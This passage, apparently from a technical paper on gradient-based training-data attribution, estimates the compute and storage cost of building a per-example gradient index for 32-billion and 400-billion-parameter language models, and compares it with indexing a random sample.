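Better compression can't remove this computation, because every example still needs a gradient. For the 32-billion-parameter model, an EOGP index of a billion examples would take only about 116 TB plus the shared matrices, but building it would take 69,000 B200-hours at the measured speed. Storing one vector per 4,096 tokens instead of 512 would make the index an eighth of the size, but it wouldn't shorten the build, because the model would still have to process every token. Each score would also cover a longer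 stretch of possibly unrelated text.

The build cost grows roughly in proportion to model size. For a 400-billion-parameter model and 15 trillion tokens, the build would take about 44 million A100-hours, or $180 million at the same price. A random sample of 5 million sequences from the same corpus would take about 7,600 A100-hours and cost $30,000, but would leave out more than 99.9 per cent of the text.
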